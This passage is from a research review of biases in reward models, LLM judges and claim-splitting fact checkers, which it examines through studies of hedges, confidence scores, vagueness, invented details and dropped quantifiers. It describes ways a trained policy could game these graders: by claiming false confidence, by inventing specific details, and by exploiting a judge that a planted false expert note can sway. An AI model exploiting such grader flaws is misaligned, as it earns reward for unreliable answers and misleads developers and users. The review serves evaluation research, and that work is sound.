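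Neither measure accounts for the size of a preference. A lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 5 points, though the larger lead would influence a policy more during training.

### Hedges and stated confidence

Two experiments from 2024 tested how reward models score expressions of certainty. The first, in *Relying on the Unreliable* by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with 30 phrases that chatbots often use, such as "I think it's". In a separate experiment, 25 people saw similar phrases and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

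| Type of phrase | Average score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

We can convert the gaps between these averages into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. The plain phrase would beat the strengthener 96% of the time and the hedge 99.7% of the time, and the strengthener would beat the hedge 94% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because scores for individual phrases vary around the averages.

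The reward model scored strengtheners such as "I'm certain" 3.2 points lower than plain statements, whereas people treated the two almost alike. A policy trained on these scores would learn to state its answers flatly, without "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure". The chatbots that Zhou and colleagues tested behaved similarly, expressing certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. However, those chatbots were GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models, which their developers did not train with OpenAssistant's reward model.

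A serious limitation of the experiment is that the scored text seems to have contained no answer. Zhou and colleagues describe each response as an opening phrase like "I think it's", with no capital city after it. Developers train reward models on whole responses, so scores for fragments may be unreliable. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example from a reward model designed to score a response at every stage. When the response to a question about the capital of Italy was "It is Rome", the score fell over the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome".

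In that example, the one-word answer "Rome" still finished with a higher score than "It is Rome", so extra words can lower the score even if they express no doubt. Many of the hedges Zhou and colleagues collected are long, such as "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". Part of the penalty for hedges, and for strengtheners, may therefore be for wordiness. The experiment also does not show whether the reward model would score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

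In the second experiment, reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used complete responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. They told the reward model that each answer should end with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then added random scores that were either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). The two versions of a response differed only in that number, so they did not need a language model to rewrite anything.

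They tested a reward model called ArmoRM and a language model called Tulu-2-DPO. Tulu's developers trained it directly on preference pairs, and researchers can calculate an implied reward from the probabilities it gives to words. The results were similar for both:

- When the two responses were identical, both models consistently preferred the one with the higher confidence score. This was true of chosen and rejected responses alike.
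- When the chosen response had a low confidence score and the rejected response had a high one, the models preferred the rejected response much more often than they did without the scores.

A reward model can reasonably prefer high confidence in a good answer, but preferring it in a bad answer is a fault, because a policy can then raise its reward by claiming to be sure when it is wrong. However, rejected responses are not always wrong. In an example from the paper, the rejected response explains how to clean a car, and nothing in it is obviously false, so high confidence in it would not be a clear mistake.

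Leng and colleagues also provide evidence that the preference affects the trained model. They trained Llama3-8B against an ordinary reward model twice, once with normal prompts and once with some prompts that asked for a confidence score. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When the models answered without reasoning first, the one trained with confidence-score prompts had a larger error on five of six test sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error rose from 0.43 to 0.55. The effect was smaller and less consistent for Mistral-7B.

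A confidence score at the end of an answer is a more artificial signal than a hedge within a sentence, and "Confidence: 2" looks odd after a fluent explanation. But the two experiments have different weaknesses, and in both, the less certain version scored lower.

### Vague breadth and invented detail

Vagueness makes a claim less informative without making it sound less certain. Bharadwaj and colleagues define it as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example, a specific answer about the benefits of exercise begins "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat" and explains how this lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says, without hedging, that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

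The researchers tested vagueness on 100 questions, mostly about language technology research. For each question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to mention a wider range of topics without giving details. It then rewrote that version to go deeper into the most relevant topic, at about the same length. Four reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of preference pairs, scored both versions.

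On average, the reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. They disagreed with the human majority in more than 50% of pairs on this feature, so they matched human judgement no better than chance. The average disagreement rate across all five features was 39.4%.

There are three reasons for caution about the vagueness result:

- **The raters were the researchers.** Paid participants judged the other four features, but vagueness required expert knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged it themselves. They knew what the study was about and may have recognised the vague answers. They were also not always sure which was better. From the agreement rate they report, we can work out that they were unanimous on 56 of the 98 pairs with a clear majority.
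- **The vague answers may have looked different.** In the example that the paper prints, the specific answer is in paragraphs, while the vague one is a series of labelled points. Reward models strongly favour structured answers, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists.
- **A skew of 61% is not large.** With 100 questions, chance alone could move the figure by up to about ten percentage points in either direction. The gap between the reward models and the human raters is stronger evidence than the skew itself.

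Bharadwaj and colleagues found the same problem in LLM judges when they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose the better response in each pair or declare a tie. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, and they chose the vague answer considerably more often. They also chose the response that flattered the user in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. These judges are now old, but the result suggests that replacing a reward model with a judge does not by itself remove a preference for vague answers.

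In these tests, the researchers decided in advance which features to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, developed a way to search for features that nobody has thought of. They applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, which was then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The search works as follows:

1. Several language models answer a set of prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
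2. Another language model looks at the scored answers and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
3. A third adds each feature to existing answers while changing as little else as possible.
4. The researchers keep a feature if it raises the reward but makes an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to choose the answer.
5. A language model proposes variations on the features that remain, and the cycle repeats.

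The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, of which ten passed a strict statistical test on new prompts. For questions about events that sound plausible but never happened, one candidate was adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. In one pair, a user asks whether an update to a video game secretly let people on different systems play together. In the original answer, the assistant says it can't verify this. The rewritten answer keeps that statement but adds an invented quotation from the game's maker.

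Wang and colleagues suspected that this was part of a more general preference. To test for one directly, they had language models add specific false details about the fictitious event while keeping the answer's length and tone the same. The added details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points (margin of error 0.51), which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning the comparison under the Bradley–Terry formula. The LLM judge preferred the version with invented details only 16% of the time.

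The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it cannot check whether an event took place. That could explain why it fails to penalise the invented details, but not why it rewards them. Perhaps specific details are usually a sign of a good answer, and the model has learned to reward them whether or not they are true.

The result may not extend to other kinds of question. Wang and colleagues found that the same reward model strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions, but not over a broad mixture of prompts. They also tested only one family of reward models, with prompts written by a language model. And a policy may never learn to exploit a preference if it rarely produces the text that would earn the reward. This is a good reason not to worry much about their finding that Skywork-V2-8B often gives higher scores to text with three spaces between words, but it is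 less reassuring about invented details, which language models produce readily.

### How the results fit together

Reward models score "I'm not sure" low and vague answers high, although both doubt and vagueness make an answer less useful. A reward model that has learned to mark down expressions of doubt would penalise "I'm not sure, maybe it's Rome", even though the claim is precise. It would not penalise "Exercise supports health" on the same grounds, because that claim is imprecise but stated with full certainty. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may also penalise vague claims less because they are harder to prove false. Testing this would require preference data as well as the scores.

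If a reward model preferred both unhedged and generic claims, a policy could raise its score by removing hedges and specific claims, which would produce a confident answer that is hard to check. Penalising hedges less would not solve this problem, because the vague answer has no hedges.

The findings on vagueness and invented detail are harder to reconcile, since several reward models favoured fewer specifics in one experiment and a single reward model favoured more in the other. But the first experiment compared vague answers with answers that covered one topic in depth, while the second added invented details to answers about events that never happened, and many of those answers contained almost nothing else. The higher-scoring response may have looked more complete in both cases, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

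The four tests also used different reward models, and no model was used in all four. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. The four results therefore show that each preference exists in at least one model, but they don't show that the preferences occur together or describe a typical reward model.

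### The missing test of scope

None of the four experiments shows whether reward models favour claims that are too broad. Zhou et al. and Leng et al. varied certainty, and Wang et al. varied whether an answer contained false details. The vagueness test comes closest, but its vague answers are broad because they mention many topics, not because their claims cover many cases. "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat" and "exercise helps with weight" are both generics, so a reward model could prefer the second without preferring any of "all", "most" or "some" over the others.

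A brief search found no experiment that changes only the quantifier in a response and compares a reward model's scores. The closest is *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026), which tests whether language models distinguish "all" from "some". For example, it asks whether all the cubes in a picture are blue when only some are. This tests comprehension, and a reward model that understands both words could still give a higher score to a response that uses the wrong one.

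The experiment would be easy to run. A prompt could say that 80 of the 100 patients in a trial benefited and ask for a one-sentence summary. The responses would be identical except for one word:

- All patients in the trial benefited.
- Most patients in the trial benefited.
- Some patients in the trial benefited.

The researchers would then repeat the test with 100 patients benefiting, and then with 30. A good grader should score "most" highest in the original test, "all" highest when 100 patients benefit and "some" highest when 30 do. If the same word scored highest every time, the grader's top score would not depend on the evidence. Removing the quantifier would show how the grader scores the generic claim. Comparing "patients in the trial benefited" with "patients benefit" would test whether the grader rewards extending a result beyond the people studied.

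Such a test would need many sentences and some controls. Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to overvalue common words, so "all" could outscore a rarer word because it is more common. Changing the number of patients helps control for this, because a preference for the word itself should stay the same when the evidence changes. Any shift in the scores would then show how much the evidence affects them.

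## How language-model judges rate hedged and generic claims

Researchers can tell an LLM judge what to assess, which they cannot do with a reward model. If they tell the judge to assess only whether an answer is correct, it should give "Rome" and "I'm not sure, but Rome" the same mark.

### The EMBER benchmark

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds hedges or strengtheners to responses without changing whether they are correct. It has two parts:

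- **2,000 question-answering items.** The judge sees a question, a reference answer and an answer written by GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot. It must reply "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct.
- **823 instruction pairs.** The judge sees one correct and one incorrect response, such as 5,000 and 500 milliseconds for "Convert 5 seconds to milliseconds", and must pick the correct one. Either response can be plain, hedged or strengthened, which gives nine versions of each pair. Judges saw every version in both orders, because they tend to favour a response for its position.

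The wordings are the 20 hedges and 20 strengtheners that chatbots produced most often in *Relying on the Unreliable*. GPT-4o inserted them, using the more common ones more often. The researchers corrected 2% to 4% of the results by hand.

EMBER's main measure is the *verdict switch rate*, the share of a judge's verdicts that change when a hedge or strengthener is added. It differs from the change in accuracy:

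verdict switch rate = right verdicts that become wrong + wrong verdicts that become right

change in accuracy = wrong verdicts that become right − right verdicts that become wrong

A judge can have a high switch rate while its accuracy barely changes. When both responses in a pair contained a hedge, Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its verdicts, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points because some changes corrected errors and others introduced them. A large change in accuracy shows that the added words push verdicts in one direction.

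### What hedges did to the verdicts

The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
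| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

Every judge accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained hedges. The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that preferred answers with added markers, but this seems to be a mistake. The main results swap GPT-4 Turbo's figures for correct and incorrect answers, as the paper's separate results for the two sets of questions show.

The paper's conclusion that more capable judges are more robust holds for the two Llama models but not for GPT-4o, which lost 19.0 points while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 5.2. The penalty also depended on whose answers the judge was marking. GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on the Bing chatbot's correct answers.

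Judges rejected more incorrect answers when the answers contained hedges. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's incorrect answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. But it also rejected far more of the correct answers, so it had not become better at finding errors. Llama-3-8B's accuracy in judging all 1,000 of GPT-4's answers fell from about 87% to 54%.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. "Seems unlikely" made up about 7% of the hedges and "I don't know" about 4%, and adding either phrase to an answer comes close to denying or withdrawing it. These two phrases could explain part of GPT-4o's drop but not most of Llama-3-8B's. People who marked 100 of the items were almost as accurate with hedges (87.0%) as without (87.3%).

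The penalty was smaller for GPT-4o when it compared two responses. It chose the correct one in 93.3% of pairs when both were plain, and in 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly below chance. It rose to 52.2% when the incorrect response had a strengthener instead of being plain, because strengtheners also count against a response. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found the same order of preference (plain, then strengthened, then hedged) in the OpenAssistant reward model.

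### When a hedge makes the weaker model win

EMBER also tested whether the penalty for hedging could change which of two chatbots a judge preferred. Llama-3-70B compared responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's in 58.6% of comparisons when both were plain, but in only 22.8% after hedges were added to GPT-4o's.

This is a larger shift than the same judge showed on EMBER's instruction pairs, where its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 72.0%. Exactly one response in each of those pairs was correct, whereas in the chatbot comparison both could be correct or both wrong, so the judge may have had little except the wording to distinguish them. The result comes from a single judge, but it suggests that a chatbot trained to admit doubt could fall behind an older one on a leaderboard even if their answers were otherwise the same.

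The researchers tried two changes to Llama-3-70B's instructions. In one, they warned the judge that expressions of certainty or doubt "may be deceiving", and in the other, they asked it to reason before giving its verdict. The table shows how many points the judge's accuracy fell when a correct response contained a hedge.

| Instructions | Pairs, with a plain incorrect response | Single answers from GPT-4 |
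|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| With a warning | 14.2 | 4.3 |
| With reasoning first | 7.7 | 13.6 |

The paper's conclusion that both changes made judges more robust holds for pairs but not for correct single answers. For those, both changes increased the penalty, and reasoning increased it by more than ten points. Reasoning may give a judge more opportunity to treat "I'm not sure" as a defect, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

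### Judges from 2025

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested newer judges alongside reward models. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases, including one towards assertive wording. To test for this bias, they had a language model rewrite pairs of responses that people had already compared, making the better response less assertive and the worse one more assertive. A second language model then checked that the better response was still better, which left 351 pairs.

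They measured the share of a grader's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. This measure excludes wrong verdicts that became right, which the verdict switch rate includes.

| Grader | Type | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose judge | 5.9% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | Reward model | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2 | General-purpose judge | 9.0% |
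| o4-mini | General-purpose judge | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose judge | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | General-purpose judge | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General-purpose judge | 35.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini | Specialised judge | 43.8% |
| Prometheus-7B | Specialised judge | 68.4% |

The stronger general-purpose judges were much less affected than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their small remaining effect may be partly noise, because judges sometimes change their verdicts for no clear reason. Across all 12 biases, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 1,087 and 118, much clearer evidence of bias.

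The four specialised judges in the test, which are language models trained further for judging, changed between 26.3% and 68.4% of their correct verdicts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest that this training may encourage judges to rely on superficial features. But the specialised judges are also small, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size, changed 23.3%, so size may explain much of the difference.

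The test cannot show how much of the effect comes from hedges, because both responses changed at once. A judge could have switched its choice because the better response sounded doubtful or because the worse one sounded sure. A good result on assertiveness also does not mean that a grader is reliable in other ways. Skywork-V2 did nearly as well as Claude on this test, but Wang and colleagues found that a reward model from the Skywork family favoured invented details.

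The newest judges in this test date from 2025, and evidence on later ones is scarce. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) still relies on the EMBER paper to show that judges penalise uncertainty. Its own experiments concern a different bias, in judges that can use tools to check the work they are marking. In one case, which did not involve hedges, a judge confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database, but still failed the program after reading a false note from a supposed expert. It gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note.

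### How models rate generic findings

None of these tests varies how many cases a claim covers. The closest evidence on scope comes from the rating experiment in *Generics in science communication*, which used two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Each person saw 18 findings. Six were written as generics, six in the past tense and six with a hedge ("the study suggests" in four, "might" in two). They rated how widely each finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to engage with it further, for example by sharing it. Each model answered the same questions in 50 fresh chats, and the researchers treated each chat as a separate participant.

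The table shows how much each group's ratings of generics on the five-point scale differed from those of laypeople (here, people without a postgraduate degree).

| Group | How widely the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |

Both models rated generics as applying more widely than laypeople did, while the two groups of experts rated them as applying less widely. DeepSeek's ratings and the biomedical researchers' differed by about one point. If experts' ratings are the right standard for scientific claims, these models are further from it than laypeople are.

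The models gave higher ratings than laypeople to findings in every form, so this does not mean that they favoured the generic form. The gap in ratings of how widely a finding applied was even larger for past-tense claims, at about 0.45 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.81 for DeepSeek. Psychologists' ratings, by contrast, fell by about half a point more than laypeople's when a generic became a past-tense claim. The models therefore seem less sensitive than experts to wording that limits a finding to the people studied. A judge with the same weakness might give "patients benefited" and "patients benefit" similar marks, even when the evidence supports only the first.

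The study found little evidence that the models penalised hedges more than people did. When a hedge was added to a generic claim, ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings fell 0.13 points more than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's fell 0.07 points more, but neither difference was statistically significant. On willingness to engage with a finding, DeepSeek was significantly more favourable to hedges than laypeople were.

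ChatGPT-5 favored the bare generic more clearly when the researchers asked which wording best reports a result, choosing it in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% for people. Its answers were still split almost evenly, with "this study suggests" chosen in the other 48%. One answer gave the reason that hedging with "might" can "dilute the message" for non-expert readers. DeepSeek chose the generic only 4% of the time, and otherwise chose "this study suggests" (56%) or the past tense (40%). The two models' answers differed too much for either model to represent LLM judges in general.

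### Why a rating is not a grade

Peters and colleagues asked the models to rate sentences on their own, whereas a judge usually compares a response with a question, a reference answer or some evidence. A model that takes generics to apply widely could judge them leniently or strictly. In the trial where 80 of 100 patients benefited, a judge might mark "patients benefit" as too broad if it takes the claim to mean nearly all patients, but would accept it if it takes the claim to mean "many patients". The high credibility ratings suggest leniency, but the models gave them without seeing evidence that might contradict the findings.

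The ratings may also reflect information from the models' training. DeepSeek often cited related research to justify its answers, so some of its high ratings may have been reasonable. Running 50 chats with one model shows how much that model's answers vary, but not whether other models would answer the same way, so the chats are not equivalent to 50 independent people.

Researchers could settle the question directly by running the quantifier test proposed above for reward models on LLM judges.

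### Turning "likely" into a number

Some judges have to assess whether a speaker is as confident as the evidence allows. They must first estimate the speaker's confidence from words such as "likely" and "possible".

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested how people and language models interpret 14 expressions of uncertainty. They showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable Maria thought it was, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Readers can't know how many pets Maria's boss has, so their own beliefs should have little influence on their answers. Ten language models answered similar questions.

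The researchers scored each answer by the share of people's answers that matched it:

score = P(k | u)

A model's score for an expression is the percentage of people's answers that match its own. For example, if 30% of people's answers for "likely" were 70, a model that answered 70 would score 30%. Always giving the most common number would score an average of 27.6%, and individual people averaged 17.6%. Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 scored 24.4%, while the small models OLMo-7B and Gemma-2B scored 11.1% and 8.1%.

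Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person. The measure gives typical answers higher scores, and the models' answers varied less than people's, so the result does not mean that the models understood the words better than people do. A judge built on one of the better models should interpret "likely" much as the average reader does, but it will not reflect how much readers differ.

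### When the judge has its own opinion

The models did worse when they could tell whether the claim was true. Belem and colleagues replaced the pets with facts from easy trivia questions, using the right answer in half of the statements and a wrong answer in the rest. The models still had to estimate the speaker's confidence, so the truth of the statement should not have mattered. Yet the six best models' estimates averaged 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, and the gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". The average difference was much larger than the one people showed.

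The effect also appeared with 400 more statements from school science questions. Nine of the ten models gave numbers about 6 to 17 points lower when the statement was false.

ChatGPT's summaries showed the same tendency. The researchers asked it to write headlines for two invented reports with nearly identical structures, each describing scientists who thought a claim "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, ChatGPT wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline misreports how sure the fictional scientists were, though it may be the more responsible of the two.

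A judge with this bias could make speakers look better calibrated than they are. Suppose it uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. Someone who says "possible" and means 50% should get 0.25 whether or not the claim is true. If the judge interprets "possible" as 75% when the claim is true and 25% when it is false, the score is about 0.06 in both cases, and a speaker who took no position gets credit for the judge's knowledge.

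*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions of probability and compared the results with those of 20 studies of people. The models differed most on "possible". Two judges could therefore disagree about whether "it is possible that patients benefit" is too confident simply because they assign different probabilities to "possible".

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, the models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The experiment did not vary hedges,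 but the result matters to developers who use a model to grade its own work. Putting the answer in the user's message reduced overconfidence without retraining.

### Telling likelihood from certainty

A judge may also need to decide which words suit a given set of numbers. Whether 80 of 100 patients benefit from a drug or 800 of 1,000 do, a similar patient is about equally likely to benefit, but the larger trial gives a more certain estimate. A good judge would accept "likely" in both cases but allow more confident wording in the second.

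*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could distinguish the likelihood of a risk from the certainty of the estimate. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of a risk and chose one of seven terms for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the certainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The simulations varied the likelihood and the certainty separately.

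The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether they used stronger words for higher values, and penalized them for leaving some of the words unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no other model did better on certainty. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers. Stating the most likely value and the equivalent sample size in the prompt did not help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

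The certainty score probably makes the models look worse than they are. The simulated estimates were equivalent to samples of 50 to 950 cases, which for a risk of 50% gives standard deviations from about 7 down to 1.6 percentage points. All of these estimates are fairly precise, so a careful person might also use only two or three of the seven phrases. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

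## Fact checkers that split a response into claims

A claim checker tests an answer one claim at a time, which makes individual errors easier to find than a single verdict on the whole answer. But claims are often qualified by words such as "usually" and "if", or by a sentence elsewhere in the answer, and splitting the answer can remove these qualifications before the claims are checked.

### From answer to score

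Many claim checkers build on FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to test short biographies. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the method to other kinds of answer. The process has five steps:

1. Extract the claims. FActScore splits every sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could check. Each describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it.
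2. Make each claim stand alone. "She won a medal" is useless as a search query, so VeriScore's extractor replaces "she" with a name. To find the name, it receives the question, up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one sentence after. FActScore leaves pronouns as they are, because it checks every claim against one known Wikipedia article.
3. Retrieve evidence. VeriScore enters the claim into Google Search and collects the titles and short extracts of up to ten results.
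4. Give a verdict. A language model marks a claim as supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. All other claims count as unsupported, including those on which the search found nothing.
5. Calculate the score.

If the extractor finds *n* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

precision = S / n

An answer with a single supported claim would have a precision of 100%, so VeriScore also measures recall, which depends on a target number of supported claims, K:

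recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers to the same type of question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes K as the median number of *supported* claims, which is usually a lower target, so results from different papers may not be comparable. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer answers.

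### Dropped quantifiers and hedges

Suppose an answer states that a drug "usually reduces pain" and the extractor writes "the drug reduces pain". A strict checker that finds exceptions will penalise the answer for an overgeneralisation that the extractor introduced. A lenient checker will accept the claim, but it would also have accepted it from an answer without "usually". Either way, the quantifier doesn't improve the answer's score. Dropping a quantifier can also raise the score of an answer that overgeneralises. If "all patients benefit" becomes "patients benefit", a few exceptions no longer make the claim false.

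These effects follow from the design of the process, and their size depends on how often extractors drop such words. The closest measurement is in *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), which asked two LLM judges whether each extracted claim followed from the original answer. The judges were told to count it as an error to turn "Most restaurants are closed on Sundays" into "Restaurants are closed on Sundays", or to drop "might" or "if". The table shows the share of claims that did not follow from the answer, with a range where the judges differed. LongFact is a set of questions on many subjects, including business and virology.

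| Extraction method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.5–0.8% | 7.1–9.4% |
| VeriScore | 0.4–0.9% | 3.0–4.3% |
| TriQua | 0.4–0.9% | 1.5–2.0% |

VeriScore's method extracted about 53 claims from the average LongFact answer, so it changed the meaning of roughly two claims per answer. These figures also include other errors, such as invented details, and the paper gives no separate rates for quantifiers or hedges. The rate could be much higher among claims that needed a quantifier or hedge. If only one claim in ten needed one, and all the errors affected those claims, the method would have altered 30% to 43% of them.

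The judges may also have missed some losses of scope, because their instructions allowed extractors to drop dates and places if the core claim stayed the same. "The drug reduced pain in Swedish hospitals" could therefore become "the drug reduced pain" without counting as an error.

RefChecker's poor result on LongFact may be partly due to its format, which forces every claim into a subject, a relation and an object. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) traces the idea of splitting text into atomic claims to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who defined an atomic fact as a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. "Most patients benefit" doesn't fit this definition because it describes a share of a group. A format designed for facts about individuals has no obvious place for "most", though this explanation is inferred from the definition and has not been tested.

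Some newer extractors are designed to prevent these losses. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) checks whether names, dates, numbers and percentages from the original sentence appear in the extracted claims. On news text, between 5% and 18% of these details were missing at first, depending on the model, although this count includes some that the model had reworded. The check would detect the loss of "80%" but not of "most". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trained an extractor with a reward that depended partly on whether each claim kept all necessary qualifiers. Verdicts based on its claims were slightly more accurate than verdicts based on claims extracted with VeriScore's prompt (an average F1 of 71.8% against 69.8%). But the reward also covered formatting and the accuracy of the verdicts, so the gain may have little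 to do with qualifiers.

### Conditions in another sentence

An answer may say at the start that a trial included only people over 65 and six sentences later that the drug prevented falls. VeriScore's extractor receives only the three preceding sentences, so it will probably extract the claim "the drug prevented falls" unless the question mentions the age limit. It usually wouldn't receive a paragraph of limitations at the end of the answer either. An answer that puts all its caveats in one place could therefore get the same score as one that omits them.

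Adding as much context as possible to each claim creates a different problem, as Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, explain. One of their examples is a claim that the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson won an athletics medal. A search for her name alone may find evidence about someone else, so the claim should call her a Swedish footballer. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her more precisely, but few documents mention all of these details, so a true claim might count as unsupported. Gunjal and Durrett propose two criteria:

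- *Decontextuality*: the claim must mean the same on its own as it did in the answer.
- *Minimality*: among the wordings that meet this requirement, the best is the one that the largest number of documents would support.

The researchers tested how adding too much context to a claim affects whether it is judged supported. A language model added context to claims from ChatGPT's answers, and the researchers then generated evidence that supported the original claim but did not support one of the added details. With a simple instruction to add context, 13.4% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% with a more restrictive instruction. The researchers reviewed these cases and judged that 72.5% and 43.8% of them, respectively, contained too much context, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. Ordinary documents might produce lower rates, because the researchers designed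 the evidence to expose the problem.

Gunjal and Durrett's own method identifies a claim's main subject, checks whether several people or places share its name and, if so, adds a detail such as a profession. It would probably not add "in people over 65" to the claim about falls, because the drug's name is not ambiguous.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, suggest checking a claim twice, once as extracted and once with all its context. They treat the missing context as a problem if the verdict changes. In their example, a man expresses support for government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim is only that he "supports government regulations", so a search that finds him opposing regulations in healthcare could change the verdict.

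For the claim about falls, the test would work only if the search found a study in which the drug failed in younger people. If it found only studies of older people, "the drug prevented falls" and "the drug prevented falls in people over 65" would both count as supported, so the test would classify the missing age limit as harmless.

### Sentences the extractor leaves out

VeriScore is right to ignore opinions, advice and fiction. For example, an answer that compares a plant pigment to a superhero's cape should not lose marks if no website confirms the comparison. Song and colleagues asked three people to compare the claims VeriScore extracts with those from SAFE, a checker that tries to extract everything. The three people preferred VeriScore's claims in 93% of 360 judgements.

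But opinions are hard to separate from uncertain claims about facts. TriQua's published extraction prompt excludes "pure opinion, value judgements, predictions, or hypothetical scenarios", and gives a sentence starting "I believe" as an example. It also requires extracted claims to keep words such as "can" and "may". The checker would therefore probably test "the drug may help children" but skip "I believe the drug will help children", though both express doubt about the same thing.

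The prompt does not exclude generics. It uses the word "generic" only for vague noun phrases such as "the scientist", which the model should replace with a name. One of its examples of a checkable fact, "Water boils at 100 degrees", is a generic that leaves out the condition of normal air pressure.

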